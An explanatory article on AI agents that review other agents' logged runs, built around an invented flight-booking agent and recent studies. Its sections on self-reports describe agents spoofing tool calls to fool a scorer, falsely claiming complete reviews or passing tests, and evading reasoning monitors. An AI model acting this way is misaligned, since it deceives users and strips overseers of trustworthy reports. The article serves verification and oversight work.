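# Using AI agents to review and improve the logged performance of other agents

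## What the reviewer does and what record it works from

Agent log review is a method for improving AI agents. One agent, the reviewer, reads the recorded runs of another, looks for recurring failures, and recommends changes to the instructions, tools, surrounding code or model training that shaped those runs. The method exists mostly because the records are too long and too numerous for people to read. An agent in regular use may produce thousands of records a week. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the record of one long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

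### Agents, harnesses and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes it as a stateless generator of responses, with no lasting memory and no way to act on the outside world. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a flight search or a database query. The model outputs a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program executes the call, adds the result to the model's next input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

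An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Some papers call the harness a "scaffold". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A reviewer also examines both, and the problem is often in the harness. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from published evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for over half of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%.

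A run is an agent's single attempt at a task, from request to final answer, and a trace is the time-ordered record of that run. In Huo and colleagues' scheme, each step of a trace can hold four kinds of information: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned.

An invented example makes this more concrete. A travel company operates a booking agent that makes 2,000 runs in a week. In 200 of them the traveller does not end up with the reservation they asked for. The company learns this only afterwards, when it matches the runs against its booking database. One of the 200 goes as follows:

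1. The harness puts the traveller's request into the model's input, along with the company's standing instructions and the list of tools. The request is for one adult, Manchester to Lisbon, Friday 12 June, under £180.
2. The model writes that it should look for flights on that date, and calls the search tool with the two cities, the date and the price limit.
3. The search tool returns three flights.
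4. The model picks the cheapest, at £142, and calls the booking tool with the flight number and the traveller's name.
5. The booking tool returns a long response: a reservation code, two pages of fare rules and, on the last line, the status "held, payment due within 30 minutes".
6. The harness cuts every tool response to its first 1,000 characters before passing it on, so the model's next input contains the reservation code and no status line.
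7. The model writes that the code confirms the booking, and gives its final answer: the flight is booked, and this is the code.
8. The harness marks the run as completed, without an error.

Half an hour later the airline releases the seat, though nothing crashed and no error message appeared. A run that misses its goal without an error is a silent failure, and a reviewer that looked only for errors would overlook it. Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the same distinction between the trace and the outcome. The agent may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The company can check the agent's claim against the database because the agent did not write it as an account of its own work.

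### The review loop

The work goes round in seven steps: record, select, diagnose, find patterns, recommend, test, apply.

The harness records each run. The reviewer, or a simple program acting for it, selects which of the 2,000 runs to read closely. The reviewer then diagnoses the failures in those runs. In the Lisbon run, it traces "no ticket" back to the shortened tool response in step 6. One diagnosis doesn't show how common a fault is, so the reviewer looks for the same fault in other runs and states how often it occurs and in which group of runs. After that, it recommends a change, which here might be a higher character limit or a booking tool that puts the status first. Somebody tests the change by rerunning recorded tasks and trying tasks the reviewer has never seen. Somebody with the authority to apply the change then does so. The changed agent produces new traces, and the process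 repeats.

A mistake in one step carries over into the steps after it. If the reviewer had blamed the model for overlooking the status line, it would probably have recommended a stricter instruction to read statuses carefully. That instruction would have done nothing, because the status line never reached the model. Qi and colleagues argue that improvement lacks direction without a reliable diagnosis, and that a diagnosis has little practical value if the system cannot act on it.

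A reviewer is separate from the agent it reviews and works after the run has ended, with access to material that agent never had. Self-correction happens during the run, as when an agent notices that a search returned nothing and tries the previous day. Some harnesses formalise this. Huo and colleagues describe methods that diagnose a failed attempt and re-execute it from the faulty step with feedback added, and they distinguish these from methods that carry lessons from one task to the next. Self-correction can save the current run, but it does not change the 1,000-character limit, and the agent cannot notice a fault if the harness has already removed the evidence.

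Live monitoring differs from review mainly in timing. A monitor watches a run in progress and can block an action before it takes effect, such as a refund of double the right amount, a mistake Kirgis and colleagues list among those found in agent logs. The monitor has one unfinished trace and very little time, while the reviewer has many finished traces and often their outcomes. Research shows a similar division. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. All sixteen of the studies they class as failure diagnosis need a completed record, while four of the nine on anomaly detection use methods that can produce results while the agent is still running. A reviewer can't prevent an action that has already happened, so an agent that can do expensive or irreversible things also needs a monitor, whose alarms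 then become useful material for the reviewer.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers used programs to analyse the logs of ordinary software well before agents existed, and Wang and colleagues build on a 2021 survey of that field. The older techniques rely on properties that agents mostly lack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list discrete states, traceable executions and components that behave in largely the same way each time in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. A conventional program also tends to throw an exception where it fails, whereas an agent can make a mistake at step 7 that doesn't show until step 50. Reflexion, a method introduced in 2023, has an agent write a short reflection after each of its own failed attempts and keep it in memory for the next one, without changing the model's weights. In 2025 researchers assembled failures for others to study. MAST catalogued 14 failure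 modes from more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems, and Who&When tested whether a language model could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The papers and tools of 2026 come closer to a working reviewer. AgentRx, which Microsoft has also released as an open-source toolkit, converts traces from different systems into one format, locates the failing step and classifies the cause. AgentFixer, as Wang and colleagues describe it, comes closest to the full loop of review and improvement because it pools failed runs and root-cause analyses, identifies recurring patterns and recommends modifications.

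Open-source tools are most mature at the first step, recording. Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, MLflow and about a dozen others capture model and tool calls with fairly little effort, but deciding what they should capture is harder.

### Where, what and how to record

Wang and colleagues compare approaches to logging on ten criteria. Three cover where in the system the logging happens, five cover what it keeps, and two cover how it collects the information. The right-hand column below applies each criterion to the invented booking agent.

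| | Criterion | What satisfies it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Execution | Events that belong to one run stay linked as one run | All eight steps carry the same run number |
| | Invocation | Each single call to a model or tool | The search call and the booking call have separate entries |
| | Communication | Messages and handovers between agents or system components | The handover, if a second agent handled payment |
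| What | Execution context | The changing state of the run, with the identity of the agents involved | The flight and traveller held in memory at step 4 |
| | Input and result | The content that went into an operation and the content that came out | The shortened text that reached the model in step 6 |
| | Runtime metadata | Times, token counts, costs | The minute at which the 30-minute hold began |
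| | Reasoning | Plans or rationales that the agent wrote out | The remark in step 7 that the code confirms the booking |
| | Permission information | What the agent had authority to do | Whether it could take a payment at all |
| How | Integrated instrumentation | Logging code inside the harness or framework | A wrapper around each tool function |
| | Boundary interception | Capture at a tool, gateway, protocol or system boundary | A relay between the harness and the airline's system |

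The two rows on "how" involve a trade-off between context and coverage. Logging code inside the harness can access the agent's context (which agent, which task, which plan), but it depends on the framework and misses whatever happens outside it. Interception at a boundary captures more of what happens outside but provides less context, so someone has to work out which agent action a given network request belonged to. AgentSight works from the outside, using probes in the operating system to observe both the traffic to the model and the effects on the machine without modifying the application. Wang and colleagues find that most approaches log from the inside and only a few combine the two.

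Where a company places its logging can change the diagnosis, even if the log is detailed. Suppose the travel company wraps its logging around the booking tool. The log then contains the tool's full response from step 5, including the status line, followed by the model's cheerful final answer. Any reader would conclude that the model ignored a plain warning. If the company instead logs the requests sent to the model, the log contains the shortened text the model received, and the fault is quickly obvious.

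That invented case illustrates the survey's repeated finding that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an analysis needs. Across the studies, Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but less often include reasoning and permissions. Logs also record work inside a single agent more fully than exchanges between agents. They argue that whether a log is sufficient depends on the task, not on the size of the trace or the number of fields. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about evaluation. An analyst may need only an agent's sequence of actions to judge what it is capable of, but also needs the full instructions and constraints to judge whether it cheated, because what counts as cheating depends on the rules.

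Later processing cannot faithfully restore what the harness never recorded, though it can produce something similar. For example, a system named Watson reconstructs candidate reasoning for an agent from its observable inputs and outputs. The result may well be useful, but it is one model's inference about another, and a reviewer that stores it alongside the recorded steps without a label will soon treat guesses as observations. Wang and colleagues therefore want structured records to mark which elements were observed, summarised or inferred.

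Frameworks log in different formats, so a reviewer that works across several of them needs a common one. OpenTelemetry, a standard for tracing software, now has conventions for agents, and research projects have built their own converters. The survey found that uniform structure does not guarantee uniform meaning, because every converter relies on rules specific to its source. For example, two airline tools might both fill a field called "status" with the word "confirmed", where one airline means that it has issued a ticket and the other that it has received the request. The entries would look identical after conversion, so a count of "confirmed bookings without a ticket" would mix real faults with normal operation. Keeping the raw record beside the converted one is a simple safeguard. FOAP, a prototype in the survey, does this and uses a language model for the conversion, but its success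 rate still fell as the events became more varied.

Wang and colleagues based these findings on a comparison of what papers describe. They did not run an experiment in which they removed a field and measured the damage, though they recommend that someone do so. Such experiments have been run for some of the fields on the list.

### What goes missing with each omitted field

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 380 runs by three agent systems. One system assembles a new team of agents for each task, one has a fixed team under a coordinator, and one is a single coding agent. In total, 220 runs failed. Three people experienced in debugging such systems read the complete trace of each failed run and marked the component responsible and the decisive step, roughly the point at which failure became unavoidable. Language-model methods then attempted the same task, first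 with the full record and then with parts of it withheld. One method receives the whole trace in a single prompt. The other is a small agent that looks up steps as it needs them, so it more closely resembles a reviewer.

The figures are the share of failures for which each method named the right component and the right step.

| What the method could see | Single prompt: component | Single prompt: step | Agent: component | Agent: step |
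|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither (outputs only) | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

"Inputs" means everything available to a component when it acted. "Metadata" means the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is the relative gain from 17% to 30% in the last column. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, which means the reviewer finds the right step in about 29 more of the 220 failures. Missing information reduces accuracy less in finding the component than in finding the step, as one would expect, since one can often guess that the web-browsing agent was at fault without knowing where it went wrong. Withholding only the inputs removes 11 of the 13 points, and withholding only the metadata removes 7.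 The two losses overlap, presumably because an input usually repeats some of the instructions in the metadata.

Two things limit how far these results generalize. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and in this comparison they gave the methods the correct answer to the task or the test results, which a company reviewing live traffic may not have. A current model would probably do better on every row. It is harder to guess whether the gap between the rows would narrow, since a stronger model might be better at inferring missing context but might also make better use of the full context. But no model could fully make up for the missing context. In the older Who&When benchmark, whose traces contain only outputs, the same team judged that a developer could not reliably assign responsibility for at least 21% of the 184 failures. That count deserves a little caution because the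 team was arguing for its own benchmark, but its reasoning is sound. A sequence of outputs shows the order in which things happened, but not what each component had seen when it made its decision.

Their method of capturing inputs is also easy to copy. They placed a relay between the agents and the model to capture every request, including its messages and settings, without changing the agents' code. In the Lisbon run, such a relay would have captured step 6.

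TraceElephant did not test the other omissions separately, so the case for recording them relies on reasoning. One such omission is the state of the environment. Airline fares and seats change by the minute, so if the trace holds only the flight the agent chose, a reviewer working on Monday cannot establish whether a cheaper one was on sale the Thursday before. A replay (running the recorded task again with something changed) will also run against different fares and seats. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues supply a runnable environment with each of their traces. A company that deals with live airlines cannot do that, but it can at least store the complete search results.

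The reviewer needs to know the agent's permissions because a log can look similar whether the agent failed to act or was not allowed to. Suppose the booking agent never calls the payment tool in some of the 200 failed runs. If the log shows that it had no permission to charge that customer's account, the remedy is to hand the case to a person or have someone reconsider the permission. Without that entry, the reviewer would probably recommend instructing the agent to always take payment, which it cannot do. The reviewer might also recommend wider access across the board without knowing why the company had restricted it.

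The harness version takes the least effort to record of any field on the list, and it is one of the easiest to forget. Suppose the 1,000-character limit came in with an update on Wednesday. With a version number on every trace, the reviewer can split the week's runs at Wednesday and see that one kind of failure began with the update. Without version numbers, it sees a 10% failure rate for the week and a range of causes. It may also compare Tuesday's traces with Thursday's prompts and conclude that the agent broke an instruction that did not yet exist. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives a fuller list of what an analyst should know about the set-up, including how the scoring works, the model's temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words) and token limit, the maximum number of iterations, any sub-agents, the available tools, the prompts and the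 error messages. Even a careful team may struggle to assemble all this. The instructions that reach a model come partly from the task, partly from the harness and partly from the company that provides the model, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw when the boundaries between these sources are unclear.

The same paper recommends that evaluators also log what the grader received, the rule it applied and its decision. A "failed" label is reliable only if the rule behind it is sound. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a benchmark because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. A reviewer that saw only the label would try to correct behaviour that had helped the user. In the invented company, the rule is simply that the database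 must contain the reservation the traveller asked for, but somebody still has to write down how the rule applies when a traveller changes their mind halfway through.

Keeping complete records creates a privacy risk, which is a bigger problem than storage. Huo and colleagues advise keeping traces at least for the duration of an agent's rollout, indexed by task, date and outcome. For a booking agent, that means names, travel dates and quite possibly passport and card numbers, in a file that a second AI agent reads in bulk. Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using public test tasks with no real users. For sensitive traces, they suggest replacing raw inputs or outputs with redacted or hashed versions (a hash is a code computed from the text that nobody can turn back into the text). Hashing whole inputs protects travellers but leaves the reviewer with no inputs it can read, as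 in the "no inputs" row of the table above. Masking only the card number takes more work but keeps the rest of the step readable as evidence.

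## How far to believe the agent's own account

Even a complete trace mixes tool calls and responses, which the harness records as they happen, with a plan, reasoning and closing summary, which the agent writes. A reviewer reads all of this as one stream, so it can easily give the agent's claim about a test the same weight as the test's output. In the invented Lisbon run, the agent wrote "the flight is booked" based only on a reservation code.

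The final answer in a log may not have been written by an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the raw traces of the Who&When benchmark and found that in 26 of 58 runs by one of its systems, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer that treated this answer as a self-report would wrongly attribute its claims to an agent.

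### Ranking the evidence

To judge whether a run succeeded, a reviewer can roughly rank the evidence by how little it depends on the agent's wording.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final environment state | The outside system, such as the booking database | Whether the goal holds at the moment of the check | It may change later, and it doesn't show what produced it |
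| Tool results | The tool, by way of the harness | What the tool returned | A tool can return "success" for a change that never took effect |
| Actions taken | The agent chooses them and the harness logs them | That the agent attempted something | An attempt can fail, or can test the wrong thing |
| Stated reasoning | The agent | What the agent wrote while working | It may leave out what drove the choice |
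| Closing summary | The agent | What the agent told the user | It may describe the plan, or a result nobody checked |

The order of the evidence depends on the question. If the reviewer wants to know whether the agent read the fare rules before it booked, the logged actions come first because the database doesn't show this.

The final state is the best evidence of success, but the time of the check matters. Ten minutes after the Lisbon run, the database would still have held the reservation, and half an hour later it would not. The database could also contain the right reservation because the traveller gave up and phoned the airline, in which case the state looks fine even though the agent failed.

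Tool results and logged actions are less reliable if the agent can write to the log, because the log is then partly self-report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some of those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls.

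An action that really happened can still prove less than it appears to. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents treat a rules file, two of the agents ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps for which the author could read the tool calls. But the study also includes cases where an agent claimed completion and none of the hidden tests passed. Missing actions need the same care. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a run in which the agent never opened eight implementation files of the library it was testing. This shows that the agent didn't inspect the source, but its tests may well have exercised those files, because the build included all eight.

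The trace often already contains evidence against an agent's claim. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model fully annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the model found an observation or message from before the failure that contradicted the agent's mistaken belief. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures are approximate because a model did the annotation, but they give a reviewer good reason to search the tool results before accepting the agent's account of them.

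### What a closing summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a September 2026 preprint by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, contains the largest measurement of this gap. They analysed 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls in total. For each session they compared up to three records: the plan P that the agent stated, the log L of its tool calls, and the report R, which is its final message. To make prose comparable with tool calls, they reduced all three to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing.

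Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{some claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}$$

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report, omission averaged 0.906, meaning that a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

To measure recoverability, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and had it try to reconstruct the types of action in the log. They scored the attempt by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the reconstruction that was right with the share of the log that it covered. The mean was 0.20, which they interpreted as a reader recovering about a fifth of what the agent did.

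Both numbers make the reports look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims, but a useful summary wouldn't list every action. The difference in length also limits recoverability, because a reconstruction that lists four actions, all correct, scores only about 0.13 against a log of 59. More important for a reviewer, the reports were about equally sparse however the session went. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A sparse summary is therefore almost no evidence of bad work, and a reviewer would gain little by using it to pick out suspicious runs.

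The other question was whether reports drift towards the plan. This takes two more definitions. Write LCS for the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of items that appear in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan, and repair measures whether the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

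$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose the invented booking agent plans to search, book and check the booking, but only searches twice and books. It then tells the traveller that it searched, booked and checked. All three items in its report match the plan, but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33. Divergence is also about 0.33, because the agent skipped one of its three planned steps.

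Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions that departed furthest from their plans, the reports resembled the plan more than the work done.

Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so repair cannot be positive. As divergence grows, so does the maximum possible repair. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and 95% of the effect remained, but that adjustment doesn't remove this dependence, and it is hard to tell how much of the effect would remain without it. They also say the result doesn't show intent or that the reports were wrong about outcomes. A reviewer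 can still use the result with little effort, by first checking any summary items that appear in the plan but not in the log.

### A model that grades claims can be too generous

The same study contains a failed experiment that matters as much as its main findings. When a claim named a file or a command, fixed rules could match it to the log. For the other claims, a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received the claim with candidate actions and judged whether the log supported it. To test the model's judgments, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

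| | Model accepted | Model rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human rejected | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, while the human reader accepted 36. The human agreed with 29 of the model's 66 acceptances, or 44%. Since the human accepted 36% of all the claims, the model's approval raised the chance that the human would accept a claim by only eight percentage points. The model's rejections were more reliable, as the human agreed with 26 of 33.

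The claims that the human reader rejected suggest what kinds of errors can go unnoticed. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, but every command it executed was a text search over the test files, and it never ran the tests. In another, the agent said it had opened a new pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained eleven calls that inspected an existing build and none that created anything. Both logs contain plenty of activity related to the claim, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence.

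Unless testing has shown otherwise, a reviewer that grades claims is probably biased in the same direction, so its count of false claims is probably too low. The adjudicator found 35.3% of claims unsupported, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treated that figure as a lower bound and drew no conclusion from it. The bias can also distort comparisons. If a change to the booking agent makes its summaries more fluent, a lenient reviewer may record an improvement in honesty that never happened. The bias might be smaller with a larger model, or with easier claims than these 99, which the rules could not classify. The only way to find out is to hand-code a new sample for the model and kind of claim in use.

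### Claims of complete work and of finished fixes

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, the test suite behind the often-repeated finding that coding agents skip files in 68% of review runs. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with 20 runs per task. One model refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Every set of files fitted into the models' context windows, and the prompts included an instruction to report how the agents had scoped the review.

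Coverage was measured directly from the tool calls. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. The table shows how the agents described their coverage in the reports from those 774 runs.

| Report of an incomplete run | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
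| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that coverage was partial | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the top two rows misleading. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% produced such a report, with rates for individual models ranging from 59% to 96%. When more capable models left something unread, their reports were no more candid than those of less capable models. Telling the agents to delegate to subagents got more files read, but reports from the runs that were still incomplete were about as misleading as before, or more so.

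The false claims hid missed defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had touched every file. Runs that admitted partial coverage missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew to look again.

This measurement is more reliable than the adjudicator's because a program established what the agent had read, and the LLM judge, given that result, only had to classify what the report said about it. The rates won't transfer to every job. A booking agent that makes three tool calls, for example, has much less to skip. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against one developer's model.

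Claims about repairs matter even more to a reviewer, since an agent may announce that it has fixed the fault under review. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten such announcements on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents work on shared problems. They looked for the promised code, such as a guard against malicious web requests, in the file each announcement named, and found it there in six of the ten cases.

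Ten cases are too few to support much, since the 95% interval for that 60% runs from 26% to 88%. None of the four failures clearly shows a fix that was never made. In two, the code existed in a different file. In one, it was in a file of the right name in another directory. In the last, the code was within the search area, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict because nobody had written down the exact rule behind it. Lei and Lei also run the platform, one of them operates the account that made the announcements, and they inspected the code without running it. Whether an agent made a fix and whether the fix is in a particular file are separate questions, and a check whose rule isn't recorded has to be taken on trust, just like the agent's own claim.

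### When the agent has checked its own work

An agent that tests its solution before finishing seems more believable than one that just stops. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more believable, using ten agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each run, LLM judges located the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was right before the agent began to check it.

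| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| Does the agent check its complete solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution is wrong, does the check reveal an error? | 61.4% |
| If the solution is right, does it pass the check? | 90.3% |
| When the check reveals an error, is the solution really wrong? | 92.7% |
| When the check passes, is the solution really right? | 51.5% |
| When the check reveals a real error, does the agent repair it? | 49.4% |

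Agents nearly always check their work, but on these tasks a passed check was about as informative as a coin toss. Luo and colleagues conclude that an error signal is usually reliable, but a pass is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

That conclusion depends on how hard the tasks are. The averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right, so there were many wrong ones that could pass the check. If the invented booking agent checked its bookings with the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 1,625 of its 1,800 good runs in a week would pass and 175 would raise a false alarm. Of its 200 failed runs, about 123 would raise an alarm and 77 would pass. A pass would then be right 95% of the time and an alarm only 41% of the time, which reverses the ranking. Silent failures that pass the check are a problem in both cases, and a reviewer that skipped every run with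 a passed check would miss all 77 of them here.

A reviewer can also use the trace to judge the quality of the agent's check, by looking at what the agent tested and whether that test could have failed. The booking agent might "verify" a reservation by confirming that the code has six characters, which would pass every seat that was held but not paid for.

### Stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. It ranks above the closing summary because the agent produces it during the work and less directly for the user. But it may not show the actual decision process. Smyth and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the causes of the behaviour. A weaker property, monitorability, requires only that an observer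 can detect behaviour of interest by reading the reasoning.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, according to the model card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that this finding rested largely on tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that it had seen no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research.

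Outside experts worried more about future models. According to Fortune (2026), several were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same network layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

Written reasoning still has some value for a reviewer today, and the published tests concern deliberate evasion more than the ordinary confusion of a booking agent. But the reasoning is often missing. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the log held summaries rather than full reasoning. A reviewer should find out which of the two its log holds before it draws conclusions from a gap.

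### Checking claims against their source

If self-reports are unreliable, a reviewer needs the trace and the final state to check them, but access to these is not enough. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called Sauron that may rely on a claim only after a separate step has checked it.

The investigating model labels each claim with a type of evidence, such as "value in the final state" or "order of two events", and a locator that identifies where the evidence is. A program fetches the cited material and, if the claim is exact, compares the values. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the fetched passage, and decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. In the running example, an agent reports Amazon spending of $1,147, while the account data it had retrieved adds up to $1,832.48.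 In its own message, the agent says only that it has updated the report.

To test verifiers, Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs from recorded runs of a personal assistant. One run in each pair had an injected fault, such as a deleted tool call or a claim of an action that never happened, and the other was a matching clean control. A verifier's score is its detection rate on the faulty runs minus its false-alarm rate on the controls, averaged over 13 kinds of fault. For nearly all of these kinds, a verifier gains nothing by flagging every run.

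| Verifier | What it could inspect | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 97% | 2% | +0.95 |
| Autorubric, with trace | Final response and trace | 84% | 13% | +0.71 |
| Gandalf, with trace | State and trace | 74% | 7% | +0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 78% | 42% | +0.36 |
| Gandalf | State and final response | 52% | 43% | +0.09 |
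| Archipelago | Changes in state and final response | 58% | 50% | +0.08 |
| Autorubric | Final response only | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

The bottom row shows how a judge performs with only the agent's account. Adding the trace helped Autorubric and Gandalf a great deal overall, but not on faults where the trace and the final state disagree. In a silent write, for example, a tool reports that it saved a value, but the value isn't there. With the trace, Gandalf scored −0.10 on silent writes and Autorubric −0.20, while Sauron scored 1.00. On mismatches between a reported value and the stored one, Gandalf scored −0.27, Autorubric −0.94 and Sauron 0.90.

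Autorubric had no access to the state, so it could check the false story only against the trace, which supported it. Its very low score may also be partly due to the scoring, which counts a refusal to answer as an error on both members of a pair. Gandalf is more instructive because it had both the trace and the state and still did not compare them. The Lisbon run is similar in that a reviewer can read the agent's answer and the shortened tool response, find them consistent, and never open the database.

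Sanayei and colleagues tested their own system, Sauron, on faults they had designed and injected, using evidence types that correspond closely to several of those faults. Sauron did much worse on TRAIL, a benchmark of errors that people annotated in real traces, where it scored between 0.51 and 0.68 out of 1 for recognising which kinds of error a trace contained. Even among the injected faults, it scored only 0.69 on actions in the wrong order, while Autorubric with the full trace scored 1.00.

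Sauron's ablations suggest that separate claim checks contribute less to its performance than the trace does. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15, while switching off the claim checks lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. A team with little money should therefore start by giving its reviewer both sources and asking it to compare them, then add a separate checker later.

### What self-reports are good for

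The agent's own account is still worth reading. A summary with four claims takes far less time to read than a log with 59 actions, and a reviewer can use the claims to decide which parts of the log to check. On 100 assistant tasks, the judge that read only final responses cost $76, against $298 for Sauron. It was much less accurate, with an F1 of 0.65 against 0.96, but that may be acceptable for a first pass over thousands of runs.

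Some facts about a run appear only in the agent's own account. In step 7 of the Lisbon run, the agent wrote that the code confirmed the booking. The logged actions would be the same whether the agent misunderstood the code, overlooked the status or never received it, so this statement helps narrow the possible explanations. An agent's intentions can also appear only in its account. One of the faults that Sanayei and colleagues injected was a statement that the agent had cut its work short because the run looked like a graded test, which no tool call would reveal. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that reading chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, although OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method "fragile".

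An agent's admissions of failure deserve more trust than its claims of success. The OverclaimBench agents that disclosed partial coverage had left files unread. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent opened its final message by stating that two functions were not implemented and asking for a decision, which is what a user needs. An agent has less to gain from falsely admitting failure than from falsely claiming success, at least until it learns in training what reviewers like to hear. An admission can still misidentify the cause of a failure, so it is best treated as a lead to investigate.

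### Turning a claim into a check

The methods above combine into a procedure that a reviewer can follow for any sentence the agent wrote about its work.

1. Split the account into single claims. "I fixed the date bug in the search tool and all tests pass" contains a change, a location and an outcome, and each can fail alone.
2. Before looking at the log, write down what record would exist if the claim were true, where it would be, and the exact rule for a pass. Lei and Lei's unreproducible verdict came from skipping that last part.
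3. Fetch the record from its source. For an action, find the call and its result. For an outcome, find the final state and also the action that verified it, because the agent may have asserted a result it never tested. For a claim that something did not happen, search the whole log.
4. Where the claim contains "all", "every" or "none", list the full set and count. Three files read out of forty do not support "I reviewed the repository", however relevant the three were.
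5. Let a program compare exact values. For the rest, give a separate model call only the claim and the fetched passage.
6. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable, and keep the locator with the verdict. If uncheckable claims go in with the supported ones, the reviewer becomes lenient by default. If they go in with the contradicted ones, it accuses agents of lying wherever the logging was poor.
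7. Have a person grade a sample of the verdicts without seeing them, and report both kinds of error. The 99 claims above were enough to expose a serious bias.

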